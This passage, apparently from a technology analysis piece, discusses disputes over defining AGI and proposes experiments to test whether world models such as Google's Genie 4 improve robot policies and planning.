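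"AGI" also lacks an agreed definition. 程 jokes that a competitor's AGI had already arrived the month before Hassabis gave his forecast. Liang reports an emerging debate over the definition, whose outcome could influence how AGI develops. AGI might be possible without generated worlds if it only has to do intellectual work at a desk. But Hassabis requires it to match the full range of human thought, which includes imagining physical events such as a cup tipping over.

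Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could resolve them. Developers could train two copies of a robot policy with the same amount of computing, one with practice in Genie 4 and one without, and compare them on a physical robot. They could give a pixel model and a JEPA the same data and see which plans better. They could also check whether the agents that now write proofs and software improve at physical tasks without learning from video. Google's claim depends mainly on the result of the first experiment, and Google hasn't published such a comparison.
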